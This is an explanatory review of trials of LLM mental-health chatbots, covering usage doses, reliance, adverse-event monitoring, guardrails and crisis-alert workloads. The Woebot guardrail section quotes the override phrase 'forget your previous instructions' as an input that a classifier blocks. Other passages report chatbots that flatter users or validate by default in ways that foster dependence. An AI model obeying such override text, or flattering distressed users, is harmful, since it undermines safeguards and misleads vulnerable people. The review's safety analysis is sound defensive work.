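*Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (2025), a pilot without a control group, grouped users by how their symptoms had changed. Among those who improved, more engagement was associated with larger falls in depression and anxiety. Because the researchers selected these users by their outcome, the result is little evidence of what would happen if someone used the chatbot more.

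### Designs that could show an effect of dose

To learn whether more use helps, researchers have to change the amount of use by chance. They could randomise the dose directly, for example by giving one group a chatbot that closes after ten minutes a day and another group one that stays open for forty. They could also randomise reminders. If reminders raise use by an average of two hours and symptoms fall by half a point more in the group that gets them, then

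effect per extra hour = difference in symptom change ÷ difference in hours = 0.5 ÷ 2 = 0.25 points

This holds only if reminders affect symptoms through use alone, but a friendly daily message might cheer people up by itself. Researchers can also randomise a feature and check whether people given it both use the app more and improve more, as the GenAI-DBT pilot did on a very small scale.

### What could 45 extra minutes do?

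Limbic's app users spent about 45 minutes longer on their material than workbook users did. Over six weeks, that is

45 ÷ 6 = 7.5 minutes a week

which is less than one of the app's eleven-minute guided sessions. The extra time was also uneven, with about 14 of the 45 minutes in the first week and five in the last.

Kai's users ended 2.15 GAD-7 points better off than the waitlist after about 16 hours, or 0.13 points per hour. If benefit grew in proportion to time, 45 minutes would bring roughly a tenth of a point. The Limbic trial could reliably detect only differences of about 1.2 points or more, so it would have missed a benefit that small. Anyone who expects a larger benefit from such short use has to explain why.

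One possible explanation is that CBT is meant to change what people do between sessions. Someone who learns in ten minutes to ask "what is the evidence?" may use the question all week, and no app log would record it. McFadyen and colleagues describe homework as a key predictor of improvement in CBT for this reason. On this view, time spent in the app matters less than whether it includes practice that people continue on their own.

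So it matters how much of that time people spent in open chat. Limbic modelled its "Let's Chat" feature on person-centred therapy, in which the therapist listens and accepts rather than leading the client through exercises. Someone who spends 20 minutes describing a dreaded presentation in open chat may feel better, but has not tested the thought that it will go wrong. The chat could still help indirectly if it brings people back to the exercises. Among Limbic's users, neither open-chat messages nor CBT exercises were associated with improvement, so the trial doesn't show which is the better use of time.

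A randomised trial from Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute is more informative about open conversation. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 UK adults talk to an LLM for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. That adds up to about one and a half to three and a half hours, more than the average Limbic user's total. Participants were randomly assigned either to talk about emotional and personal matters or to debate UK policy.

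People who talked about their feelings ended the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse (interval 0.01 to 0.11) than those who talked about politics. The difference is tiny, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if talking to a chatbot about feelings were beneficial in itself. The participants came from the general population, so many had little to improve, and the model, Llama 3.1, had no instructions to deliver therapy. The trial is therefore a better guide to confiding in a general assistant than to using a therapy chatbot.

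### Four weeks with Ash

Users of Ash, the purpose-built chatbot, spent far longer with it than participants in any of these trials spent with theirs. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,284 people who started using Ash between January and June 2026, with no control group. Participants answered single questions in the app at the start and after four weeks.

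| | Start | Week 4 | Within-group d |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Life satisfaction (0 to 10) | 4.96 | 5.46 | 0.20 |
| Satisfaction with relationships (1 to 9) | 4.50 | 5.03 | 0.25 |
| Sleep quality (0 to 10) | 4.38 | 5.02 | 0.26 |
| Days out of the house in the past week | 4.83 | 5.10 | 0.14 |
| Belief in having special abilities (1 to 4) | 2.19 | 2.18 | −0.02 |

The last question was a check for harm, because chatbots that flatter people might inflate their view of themselves. It showed no change.

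The improvements are small, and regression to the mean could produce them. Starting scores explained 28% of the variation in life satisfaction four weeks later, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.53. If these users' normal level is 6.0 and they downloaded Ash during a bad spell at 4.96, their expected score a month later is

6.0 + 0.53 × (4.96 − 6.0) = 5.45

almost exactly what the researchers observed. A normal level of 6.0 is plausible, since the average across wealthy countries is 6.7. Van Swearingen and colleagues acknowledge that regression to the mean or natural recovery may explain the changes.

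The median user was active on 19 of 28 days and had 36 sessions, 510 messages and 2,341 minutes (39 hours) of recorded use. Dividing these medians gives about an hour but only 14 messages per session, so the recorded time probably includes periods when people were doing other things, even though the researchers capped each session at 120 minutes.

People who used Ash on more days ended the month slightly better off. Each additional active day was associated with a life satisfaction score 0.027 points higher after adjustment for the starting score, so ten more days corresponded to about a quarter of a point on the 11-point scale. Days, sessions and minutes each explained between 0.6% and 1.2% of the remaining variation in the four measures of daily functioning. The number of messages had no reliable association with these measures. The researchers conclude that encouraging people to return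 regularly may work better than encouraging long conversations. It would be reasonable to test this in a trial of reminders, but the data don't support it as advice, because people whose lives are going better may find it easier to keep a daily habit.

The study sample also leaves out most of the people for whom Ash did nothing, because it includes only users who completed the week-four questionnaire. In a random sample of 1,000 users, the medians were 11 active days and 264 messages, about half those in the study sample, and even this group included only people still using Ash in the fourth week. Two of the four researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, and a third received a stipend from the company.

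### When heavy use becomes reliance

The features that bring people back to a chatbot may also make it hard to stop. Vecchione and colleagues followed 18 interviewees for up to six months, eight of whom kept a diary for four weeks. The researchers argue that companies design general assistants to maximise engagement, with human-like manners, validation by default, instant replies and few natural stopping points. An assistant keeps replying when a friend would get tired or change the subject.

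Participants valued the support but also described dependence and one-sided validation. Several noticed these problems and carried on. One realised how far things had gone only when they thought, "why do I feel so upset by this conversation?" The researchers caution against calling this overuse, because many participants had nowhere else to go. For someone who can't afford therapy, two hours a night with ChatGPT may be a symptom of that problem rather than its cause. Interviews like these are useful for learning how reliance develops and which features to test. They can't establish how common reliance is or whether the chatbot made anyone worse, especially as the researchers recruited only people who already used one every week.

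Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, where people talk to fictional characters, including romantic partners and mentors. About a year later, 439 of them answered again. Those who had used the chatbots most intensively at the start tended to still do so. People with high use at the second survey spent less time with others in person and had lower well-being.

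The researchers read this as evidence that chatbots displace human contact, but the link is very weak. Someone whose use was one standard deviation above average spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with people, and each standard deviation of time with people went with 0.14 more well-being. The path through human contact is the product of the two:

−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02 standard deviations

The direction of cause and effect is also uncertain. The second survey measured chatbot use, time with people and well-being at the same time, so people may have turned to a chatbot because they had lost contact with friends. The effect could also run both ways in the same person. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) describes earlier research in which people took up AI companions because they were lonely, and continued use then deepened their isolation. Only a third of the original sample answered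 the second survey, including 108 people who had stopped using Character.AI, so we know little about how the rest of the sample fared.

### The 28-day ChatGPT experiment

People often cite a randomised study by Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, as proof that heavy use makes people lonely. It appears to be the same 28-day experiment that Shi and colleagues drew on. Researchers from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to talk to GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to talk about personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked.

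Participants who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier at the end, socialised less, and scored higher on emotional dependence and problematic use, after adjustment for their starting scores. But the researchers did not randomise time spent, so this is only a correlation, as in the Ash data, though in the opposite direction. Lonelier people may have chosen to use the chatbot for longer. Average use was 5.3 minutes a day, barely above the minimum, and the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes, so the study also provides little evidence about people who spend hours a day with a chatbot.

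The random assignment supports causal conclusions only about voice and topic, and even those are weaker than they look. After adjustment for time spent, people with either voice were slightly less lonely than people who typed, and people given personal topics were slightly lonelier but less dependent than people who chose their own. However, voice also changed how long people talked, from 4.4 minutes a day with text to 6.2 with the expressive voice, so adjusting for time can undo the balance that random assignment created. Everyone used a chatbot, so the small average falls in loneliness and socialising over the month may reflect the season, as Fang and colleagues acknowledge.

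### Experiments on warmth and on stopping

The trial by Kirk and colleagues gives firmer evidence on attachment because it randomised how strongly the chatbot sought a relationship. The researchers used a steering vector, an adjustable change to a model's internal signals, to create five versions ranging from cold and formal to very warm. People liked the warmer versions more at first, but the difference in how engaging they found them shrank from 11 points out of 100 to 4 over 20 sessions. Sadness at the end of the conversations grew, and over the month it was 6 points higher with the warmer versions. Users of the warmer versions were also more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Emotional and social health did not differ between users of the warm and cold versions.

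Attachment peaked with moderately warm models and fell again with the warmest. The researchers estimate that for every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, one additional person came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. They present this as a possible sign of dependence, but it rests on a one-sided test and is not a diagnosis. The trial randomised how warm the chatbot was, not how much people used it. A separate group of 1,506 people had only one conversation, but they were recruited for a different study, so comparing them with the four-week group does not show what a month of use does.

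The best test of whether the amount of use matters is *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), in which 625 US adults who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day gave up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 services, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent on other devices.

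People who stopped using ChatGPT for two weeks became less lonely than those who stopped for a day, by 0.10 standard deviations, and saw more people in person. Two weeks after the experiment, the gap in loneliness was 0.16. Their emotional state and general well-being did not change reliably. Some wrote that they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues questions they would otherwise have asked ChatGPT. This may explain how an assistant used mostly for practical tasks could affect loneliness.

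Because participants were randomly assigned to groups, this design supports a causal reading, with some reservations. Participants knew their group and rated their own loneliness. Those in the two-week group earned $80 for complying, compared with $5.71 for a day, which probably helps explain why 14% of them left before the end, compared with 26% of the others. If the lonelier members of one group were more likely to leave, the comparison would be biased, although an analysis that allowed for uneven dropout gave similar results. About a fifth of those who finished the two weeks had used an AI assistant at some point.

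People's daily minutes of use before the experiment made no difference to how much they benefited from stopping, but those with older accounts benefited more. A simple dose effect does not easily explain this pattern. Only 3% of the conversations that participants shared were about relationships or personal reflection, so the result does not show what would happen if someone gave up a chatbot they used for anxiety. The trial also included only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, and those who rely on a chatbot most for emotional support were probably the least likely to agree.

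## How did the trials look for harm, and what did they find?

Researchers who look for harm in trials of therapy chatbots mostly count health events, as they would in a trial of a drug or medical device. Few of these trials measure loneliness or dependence, which build up slowly.

### What counts as harm

An adverse event is any harmful health event during a trial, such as a broken wrist or a panic attack, whether or not the treatment caused it. Researchers ask about all such events because nobody can be sure at the time what caused them. If one randomised group has clearly more events than the other, the treatment is the likely reason.

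ISO 14155, the international standard for clinical studies of medical devices, classes an adverse event as serious if it leads to death, life-threatening illness or injury, permanent impairment, a stay in hospital, or treatment needed to prevent such outcomes. A night in hospital with appendicitis is therefore serious, while a month of severe anxiety at home usually is not. Researchers also judge whether the product contributed to an event, and call the event device-related if it did.

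Symptom deterioration is a worsening in someone's questionnaire score that is too large to be measurement error. NHS Talking Therapies uses a rise of at least 4 points on the GAD-7 or 6 on the PHQ-9. Researchers can calculate deterioration from scores they already have, and it can identify people who got worse but would never describe a gradual decline in mood as an "event".

### Limbic Care's weekly question

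In the Limbic trial, McFadyen and colleagues asked people in both groups every week whether they had had "any new adverse physical or mental health events". Anyone who said yes described what had happened. Clinical researchers checked the descriptions against the ISO criteria once a week so that they could direct people to crisis support, but they never had to direct anyone there.

| | App | Workbook |
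| --- | --- | --- |
| People analysed | 322 | 209 |
| Reported at least one event | 37.0% | 38.3% |
| Events per person | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Serious events | 0 | 0 |

The reports ranged from injuries and infections to anxiety, work stress and family conflicts. App users made 190 reports and blamed the app in only one, for not relieving the person's stress at work. That is about 0.5% of their reports, although the paper gives 0.05%. In several other reports, users said the app had helped.

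McFadyen and colleagues had predicted that the app would be safer than the workbook, and they concluded that the two were comparable. The comparison can only rule out a large difference. More than a third of people reported a problem within six weeks, mostly for reasons unrelated to the trial, so groups of this size can reliably reveal only a gap of about 12 percentage points or more. If the app had harmed 2% of its users, that would be about six people, too few to stand out among the reports of colds, arguments and other unrelated problems.

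About 15% of the weekly surveys were missing. For the statistical comparison, the researchers estimated the missing answers from people's characteristics and earlier reports. This works well when people skip a survey because they are busy, but if someone stops answering because of a crisis, their earlier reports may give no sign of it. The percentages in the table equal 119 of 322 people and 80 of 209, so the researchers appear to have counted every missing survey there as a week without an event.

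App users could also rate their conversations. They rated 1,222, marking 615 as helpful, 105 as unhelpful and one as harmful. The paper does not explain the other 501. A CBT therapist reviewed the conversation marked harmful and judged the chatbot's behaviour benign. Ratings like these are a good way to find replies that upset people, but a much worse way to find replies that please people without helping them, such as warmly agreeing with a user that everyone at work thinks they are a failure.

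The paper reports average changes in symptoms and does not count the people who deteriorated, but the averages allow a rough estimate. GAD-7 scores changed by −2.46 points with the app, with a standard deviation of 3.94. If the changes follow a bell curve, a rise of 4 points lies

(4 + 2.46) ÷ 3.94 = 1.64 standard deviations

above the average, and about 5% of app users would have got at least that much worse. The same calculation gives 4% for the workbook. On the PHQ-9, with its threshold of 6 points, it gives about 2% for the app and 3% for the workbook. These figures don't suggest that the app made people worse. They do suggest that around 16 app users finished the trial substantially more anxious than they began it, which a count of zero serious events does not convey.

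The true number of people who got worse may be slightly higher. In some analyses, McFadyen and colleagues left out nine people, five of them app users, because their scores had changed so much that the researchers suspected measurement error. The published average changes cover 317 app users and 205 workbook users, which are the totals without those nine. Removing extreme values is a common way to make an average more stable, but a safety analysis should look at these people first, because anyone who got much worse would be among them.

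### Woebot's guardrails, step by step

Campellone and colleagues relied more on preventing harm in the generative version of Woebot. They surrounded the LLM with guardrails, checks that block, replace or redirect unsafe exchanges. Each message and reply went through these checks:

1. A classifier looked for clear intent to harm oneself or others, or a recent act of that kind. If it found either, the program kept the message from the LLM and offered a list of helplines.
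2. Another classifier checked whether the message was on topic. The team had trained it on answers from internal testing, so that it would accept typos such as "maybr" but stop gibberish and commands such as "forget your previous instructions". The program then steered the user back to the question.
3. The software added written rules to every prompt. The LLM was not to diagnose, give medical advice, answer off-topic questions or use offensive language, even when repeating the user's own words. If it could not answer, it was to apologise and repeat its request.
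4. Microsoft's Azure service, which hosted the LLM, ran its own filter on both the prompt and the reply, looking for hate, sexual violence and self-harm.
5. The software checked that the reply had the required format and contained no word from a banned list. Only then did the user see it.

Before the trial, testers tried the chatbot as 42 invented people, each with a name, an age, a brief mental health history, a current mood and three negative thoughts to work on, and found no violations. After the trial, two team members read all 2,207 generated replies, and the lead researcher settled any disagreements. Every reply passed, meaning it gave no advice or diagnosis, contained nothing offensive and did not answer an off-topic question.

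Reviewers noted four unwanted replies. Three were in Spanish, to one user who had written a message in Spanish. The fourth went to someone who had said only that they felt hungover. Woebot's reply attributed this to heavy drinking, which it linked to "having a good time and creating memories". That is a poor reply to a person with a drinking problem, but it broke none of the rules. The paper reports no failures in its results but later describes the three Spanish replies as "a guardrail break", so its 100% success rate depends on what the reviewers counted as a failure.

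The review also covered only what the LLM wrote, so it could not show how many worrying messages the first classifier missed or how many harmless ones it stopped. The classifier flagged at least one message from 25% of people with the generative version and 17% of those with the scripted one, a difference that could easily be due to chance with about 80 people in each group. (The paper's table lists two people with two flags in the generative group, but the percentages and the group total fit only if there were five.) Both rates are still high for a two-week trial that excluded anyone with a suicide plan or intent, or an attempt in the past year, so either many flags were false alarms or the screening questions missed people at risk.

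Campellone and colleagues report no serious or device-related adverse events in either group. They do not give a total for all adverse events, so Woebot's record cannot be compared with Limbic's.

### The people who read Therabot's messages

Therabot's users could write about anything, and the LLM composed its own replies, so the Dartmouth team had staff oversee the chatbot. Heinz and colleagues report that staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as expressions of suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies, such as medical advice. The Therabot group had 106 people, so there was about one safety intervention for every seven users.

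Jacobson said on the podcast Depresh Mode (*Ep. 209 Nicholas Jacobson*, 2025) that the team monitored every message to and from Therabot in "near real-time". He read almost all of them himself in the first half of the trial. Hepburn's *The Generative AI Therapy Chatbot Will See You Now* reports that trained clinicians and researchers reviewed the replies. The Mental Elf, a blog on mental health research, points out that they did so only after Therabot had sent them. Users could therefore read bad advice before any human saw it, and staff then contacted them to correct it.

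Therabot's team spent two of the five years of development on safety, including a classifier that detects a growing risk of crisis. When it detected one, a button flashed that connected the user to 911, the 988 suicide and crisis line or a text line, and a member of staff called or texted the user. Therabot kept talking even if the user ignored the button and the calls. Jacobson told Hepburn that he would rather people stayed with something they were already willing to use. Woebot's designers instead kept flagged messages from reaching the LLM. Neither trial tested which approach is safer.

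The two teams also defined risk differently. One message that set off Therabot's emergency button mentioned feeling overwhelmed and having "thoughts of not wanting to be here". That message does not express clear intent, so it would not obviously meet the definition behind Woebot's classifier. A wider definition covers more people at risk, but also people who, as Jacobson says, talk about death with no intention of acting.

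Depressed people often have suicidal thoughts, and Therabot's users typed theirs into an app that staff were reading, so the 15 safety interventions are not 15 harms caused by Therabot. The trial had no such messages from the 104 people on the waitlist, so it can't show whether they had suicidal thoughts more or less often than Therabot's users. The 13 corrections are better evidence about the chatbot because they concern what it wrote.

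Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that in earlier tests, more than 90% of Therabot's replies were consistent with best practice. This made the team confident enough to start the trial, but as many as one reply in ten still fell short. Thirteen corrections in four to eight weeks look few by comparison. The chatbot may have improved since then, or staff may have contacted users only about the worse replies. Michael Heinz, who led the trial, said that a study team must be able to step in, "possibly right away", and that no generative AI is ready to work in mental health without supervision.

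Tulbure and colleagues write that the Therabot trial noted no adverse events, even though staff had to act on safety concerns. Both can be true if the researchers treated suicidal thoughts as part of participants' existing depression. Readers who search only for "adverse events" would miss the trial's most informative safety data.

### Trials that did not look

Of the 39 randomised trials that Sohn and colleagues reviewed, 23 reported no systematic safety monitoring and no adverse-event data. They contrast this with drug trials, where such reporting is routine. Among the exceptions, one trial had a procedure for detecting suicide risk, and another reported that no serious adverse events were related to taking part. If nobody asked the participants in the 23 trials about harm, the absence of reported harm is not evidence that the chatbots were safe.

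Some recent pilots have monitored safety more carefully, though with few people or no control group. In Tulbure and colleagues' study of 19 students, therapists could read the conversations, and the chatbot was set to flag any mention of self-harm or abuse for them to follow up. It raised no alerts, and no student reported feeling worse because of it. In *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, 8% of participants triggered an automatic safety alert. Staff reviewed every alert within two hours and decided that they didn't need to contact anyone. This is evidence that a team can keep up with its alerts in a small, short study, but it doesn't show how many people in distress the software missed. Glasner, Michero and Stewart (2026) note in *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* that research on this kind of human oversight is still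 limited.

### What zero events can rule out

No serious event among Limbic's 322 app users is good news, but it does not mean that the risk is zero. Suppose each user has a probability p of a serious event during the six weeks. The chance that n users all escape one is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Statisticians usually ask which value of p would make that chance as low as 5%. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, the answer is approximately

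p = 3 ÷ n

This is the rule of three. For the Limbic app,

3 ÷ 322 = 0.0093, or 0.9%

The results are therefore compatible with a true rate of serious events of up to about 0.9% over six weeks. Among a million users, that would mean about 9,300 events every six weeks. Allowing for the missing surveys raises the limit to about 1.1%, or 11,000 events.

| What did not happen | Number observed | Highest compatible rate | Per million |
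| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious event, Limbic app, six weeks | 0 of 322 people | 0.9% | 9,300 people |
| Serious event, generative Woebot, two weeks | 0 of 81 people | 3.7% | 37,000 people |
| Broken rule in a generated Woebot reply | 0 of 2,207 replies | 0.14% | 1,400 replies |

The limit for Woebot's replies is somewhat higher than the rule gives, because the rule assumes independent observations and these replies all came from conversations with the same 81 people. For the 19 students in Tulbure and colleagues' pilot, the limit is about 15%, which is too high to rule out much.

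These figures are the highest rates consistent with the data, and the true rates could be far lower. They also include serious events from every cause. In any million adults, thousands will go into hospital within six weeks whether or not they use a chatbot, so 9,300 events would not mean that the app had harmed 9,300 people. Finding out how many it had harmed would require a very large comparison group.

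A trial can miss a rare harm that would affect many people if the app were widely used. If the app caused a serious event in one user in 1,000 over six weeks, a trial with 322 users would have a 72% chance of recording none. Among a million users, there would be about 1,000 such events in the same period. To rule out a rate above one in 10,000, researchers would need about 30,000 users with no events. Kai's trial, one of the largest of an LLM chatbot for mental health, had 995 participants, and only some of them used the chatbot.

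### Why the trials understate the risk

The rule of three assumes that future users will resemble the people in the trial, and they will not. McFadyen and colleagues excluded people who said they were at risk of harming themselves or others, frequent drug users, heavier drinkers and anyone whose psychiatric medication had recently changed. Kai's trial and the Swedish trial of web-based CBT also excluded people at acute risk of suicide. These exclusions protect people in danger from an untested product, but a bad reply could hurt those same people most, and a public app has no researcher to screen them out.

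A small excluded group can account for much of the harm. Suppose 2% of an app's public users are at high risk and 5% of them have a serious event within six weeks, compared with 0.1% of everyone else. The overall rate is

0.02 × 5% + 0.98 × 0.1% ≈ 0.2%

which is twice the rate that a trial without them would find. Half of all the serious events would happen to one user in fifty.

Close supervision also lowers the measured risk. Staff intervened 28 times in the Therabot trial, and nobody knows what would have happened without them. In *AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms*, researchers switched the chatbot on only for scheduled sessions, so no participant could use it alone in the middle of the night, when Therabot use rose, according to Dartmouth. Jacobson plans to have staff read only flagged messages in later trials, and to reduce supervision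 as the evidence of safety grows. That is a sensible way to make the tool affordable, but each step relies more on the software to detect trouble, so the safety record from the earlier trial no longer fully applies.

The trials were also too short, and participants used the chatbots too little, to reveal harms that take months to develop. Limbic's users spent an average of an hour with the app over six weeks, and Woebot's trial lasted two weeks. Someone who gradually stops confiding in friends, or who puts off seeing a doctor because the chatbot is helping a little, would probably finish either trial without a recorded adverse event.

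Self-reports can miss even sudden events. Suppose 5% of adults like those in the Limbic trial go into hospital in a normal year, for any reason. Over six weeks, the 531 people analysed should then have had about

531 × 0.05 × 6 ÷ 52 ≈ 3 admissions

and the chance of none at all is about 5%. The participants may have been unusually healthy or lucky, but some may also have been in hospital when the survey arrived, or have thought it was none of the researchers' business. Reading messages, as the Therabot team did, avoids this problem only for the things people choose to tell the chatbot.

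Safety results go out of date as quickly as comparisons with general assistants do. The trial that limited its chatbot to scheduled sessions used GPT-3.5-Turbo as it was in October 2023, and its results came out in 2026. A newer model may well give better replies, but it may also fail in new ways. Limbic runs fixed versions of its LLMs so that the app's behaviour does not change unnoticed, so a safety result lasts until the company changes the version. Some of the protection comes from the surrounding software and could survive such a change. Campellone and colleagues suggest removing guardrails one at a time to measure how much each contributes, which would also show how much a product's safety depends on its particular LLM.

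## What monitoring does a public deployment need?

Once a chatbot is open to the public, no researcher turns away people at acute risk, and usually nobody reads messages as they arrive, so the service needs routine monitoring to replace both protections. It has to screen people when they sign up, check every message for signs of danger, follow a set procedure when it finds them, and have staff review conversations. It also has to repeat symptom questionnaires, collect reports of harm, re-test the chatbot whenever its model changes, and decide in advance what would make it stop offering the chatbot. How much work this takes depends largely on how many users are in crisis.

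### How many users show signs of crisis

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates how often ChatGPT users show such signs. The table below gives these shares, and its last column multiplies them by the 900 million weekly users that OpenAI reported in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026).

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
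| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.35 million |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 630,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.35 million |

Some people show more than one sign, so the rows overlap. The message figure for suicide also includes implicit signs, while the user figure counts only explicit ones. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change significantly, because such conversations are rare and small changes in method have a large effect on the numbers.

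These figures don't show that ChatGPT makes people suicidal. About one in twenty US adults reports serious thoughts of suicide in a given year, according to US government health surveys, so any product with hundreds of millions of users will reach many people who have them. The share is likely to be much higher for a therapy chatbot than for a general assistant, as the many flagged users in Woebot's trial suggest.

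### Screening at sign-up

Screening identifies people who need more than a chatbot and are willing to report their symptoms. The PHQ-9 includes a question about thoughts of self-harm or of being better off dead, so a service that uses it has to act at once when someone reports such thoughts.

According to the US Food and Drug Administration's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025), a panel discussing a hypothetical prescription chatbot said that a clinician should first evaluate each patient rather than rely on a questionnaire alone, partly because drug use or a metabolic illness can cause psychiatric symptoms. The panel also said that the patient and clinician should agree beforehand on what to do if symptoms get worse. A public app has no prescriber, so the service would have to ask each user for an emergency contact or a doctor's name.

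Screening may miss people who hide their symptoms to get access, or who are well when screened but become suicidal months later. It can also push people towards something less safe, because someone turned away by a therapy app can use a general assistant that does not screen its users.

### Checking each message: a worked example

After sign-up, a classifier checks what each user writes. When the danger is rare, even a good classifier raises mostly false alarms. In an invented example, a service handles 100,000 conversations, and in 150 of them the user is at real risk of suicide. If the classifier catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it raises about 140 correct alarms and 1,000 false ones.

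real alarms = 150 × 0.95 = 142.5

false alarms = 99,850 × 0.01 = 998.5

share of alarms that are real = 142.5 ÷ 1,141 = 12.5%

The detector raises about 1,140 alarms, one in eight of them real, and misses seven or eight people. OpenAI compares this to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones.

If a trained reviewer needs 15 minutes per alarm, 1,141 alarms take about 285 hours. If the 100,000 conversations arrive over a week, the service needs nine or ten people who each spend 30 hours a week on reviews. If they arrive in a single day, 12 people have to be reviewing at all times. Keeping one post filled around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or between five and six reviewers, so the service would need nearly 70.

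The same detector applied once a week to each of ChatGPT's 900 million users would raise about 10 million alarms, which would take about 86,000 reviewers to handle. A company with that many users has to rely mainly on automatic responses.

A service can reduce the workload by raising the alarm threshold or adding a second automatic check, but it will miss more people either way. These figures are invented too.

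| Detector | Alarms | Share that are real | People missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 1% | 1,141 | 12% | 7 or 8 |
| Catches 80%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 220 | 55% | 30 |
| First detector, then a second check that clears 80% of false alarms and 5% of real ones | 335 | 40% | 14 or 15 |

The stricter detector in the second row saves about 230 hours of review but misses 22 more people. The second check looks better, but only if it makes different mistakes from the first detector. Two classifiers trained on similar data may both miss the same indirect message.

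If 2% of conversations on a therapy app involved real risk, the original detector would raise 2,880 alarms, two thirds of them real, but it would miss 100 people. Reviewers would find the alarms more believable than in a setting where risk is rarer, but the detector would also miss more people.

Detectors that read one message at a time can also misjudge risk. "I don't want to be here" could be about a party, and a person's intentions may become clear only over weeks of messages that each look harmless. A classifier that reads the recent history can catch more of these cases, but it requires storing more of what people confide.

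### Responding to an alarm

The response should be fixed in advance, because replies that an LLM generates on the spot may be good for one user and bad for the next. At a minimum, the user should see the right helpline for their country and have a quick way to reach a person. The FDA panel suggested a "single tap" button for this. A user can ignore both, so some services also contact the user or someone close to them. In February 2026 OpenAI said that parents already received safety notifications about teenagers' use of ChatGPT, and that adults would soon be able to name a trusted contact.

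Different responses need different thresholds. If someone writes that they would "die of embarrassment" during a presentation, showing them a helpline is a small nuisance. Alerting their mother is much worse, and with the detector in the example, seven of every eight such alerts would be mistaken. People who learn that a careless phrase can trigger a call home may also stop writing honestly. The young people in RAND's survey who had told nobody about their chatbot may be the most easily put off.

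### Testing what the model says

In most products the LLM also writes some of the replies to people in distress, so the service needs to test those replies. OpenAI used more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations of each type and automatically scored the replies against its own definition of a good one.

| Type of conversation | GPT-5 of August 2025 | GPT-5 of October 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
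| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 27% acceptable | 92% acceptable |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% |

Clinicians found 39% to 52% fewer undesired replies from the October model than from the older GPT-4o. They agreed on only 71% to 77% of replies, so the standard for an undesired reply is uncertain. OpenAI deliberately chose hard cases, so failure rates in ordinary use should be much lower. The company also wrote the definitions, ran the tests and sells the model. Still, the table clearly shows how much one update can change a chatbot's behaviour towards people with severe symptoms.

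OpenAI reports that its models stayed over 95% reliable in long conversations about self-harm and suicide. A test of single replies or one long conversation can miss what happens over the following weeks. Min, Chandra and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Remembering Is Not Enough*, using simulated users based on the donated chat histories of 22 people. Each simulated user had 60 sessions with an assistant that remembered earlier ones. In some runs, the researchers inserted a crisis involving suicidal thoughts, self-harm or severe anxiety after 30 sessions, and the user either returned to the subject later or never mentioned it again. Other runs contained no crisis. There were 14,256 simulations in total.

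The researchers worked with three mental health professionals to define which support suits each stage of recovery. Someone in immediate danger needs help to calm down and stay safe, while someone who is recovering may be ready to plan long-term care. After a crisis, 7.4% of the assistant's advice was suited to a later stage of recovery than the user had reached, compared with 2.3% in matched calm parts of the same simulations. The rate was highest, at 18%, when the user's recovery had stalled.

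The assistant wrote something plainly unhelpful in only about 2% of sessions, but it often left out support that the clinicians expected. When users did not return to the subject, it left out such support in 59% of the sessions assessed for suicidal thoughts, 61% for self-harm and 83% for anxiety. When users did return to it, the shares were 31%, 38% and 67%. The most common omissions were following up and helping to plan the next steps. A filter that looks for dangerous sentences would find almost nothing wrong with such conversations. A service could program a check-in for the day after every confirmed alarm rather than rely on the LLM to follow up.

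A small LLM simulated the users, and the assistant was Gemma 4 31B, an open model without the safeguards of a commercial product. The percentages therefore can't be applied to ChatGPT or Limbic Care. The method is more useful than the percentages because a service can test its own chatbot over the same simulated months without putting anyone at risk.

### Reviewing conversations that raised no alarm

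Staff who read only flagged conversations will never see what the detector missed. Reading a random sample of the others works poorly for rare dangers. In the example, about 98,860 conversations raised no alarm, including seven or eight that should have. A random sample of 500 would include one of those only about 4% of the time. Reviewers are more likely to find misses among conversations that scored just below the alarm threshold.

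Random samples are much better for finding common faults. If the chatbot sympathised instead of guiding the user through the exercise in 20% of sessions, 500 random conversations would put the rate between about 16% and 24%, which is precise enough to show that the tool was often not delivering CBT.

Staff who review conversations make mistakes, especially after reading hundreds of harmless ones. A service could mix in conversations with known faults to see how many its reviewers notice. It also has to tell users that staff may read what they write, which may deter people who chose a chatbot for its privacy.

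### Symptom questionnaires, incidents and updates

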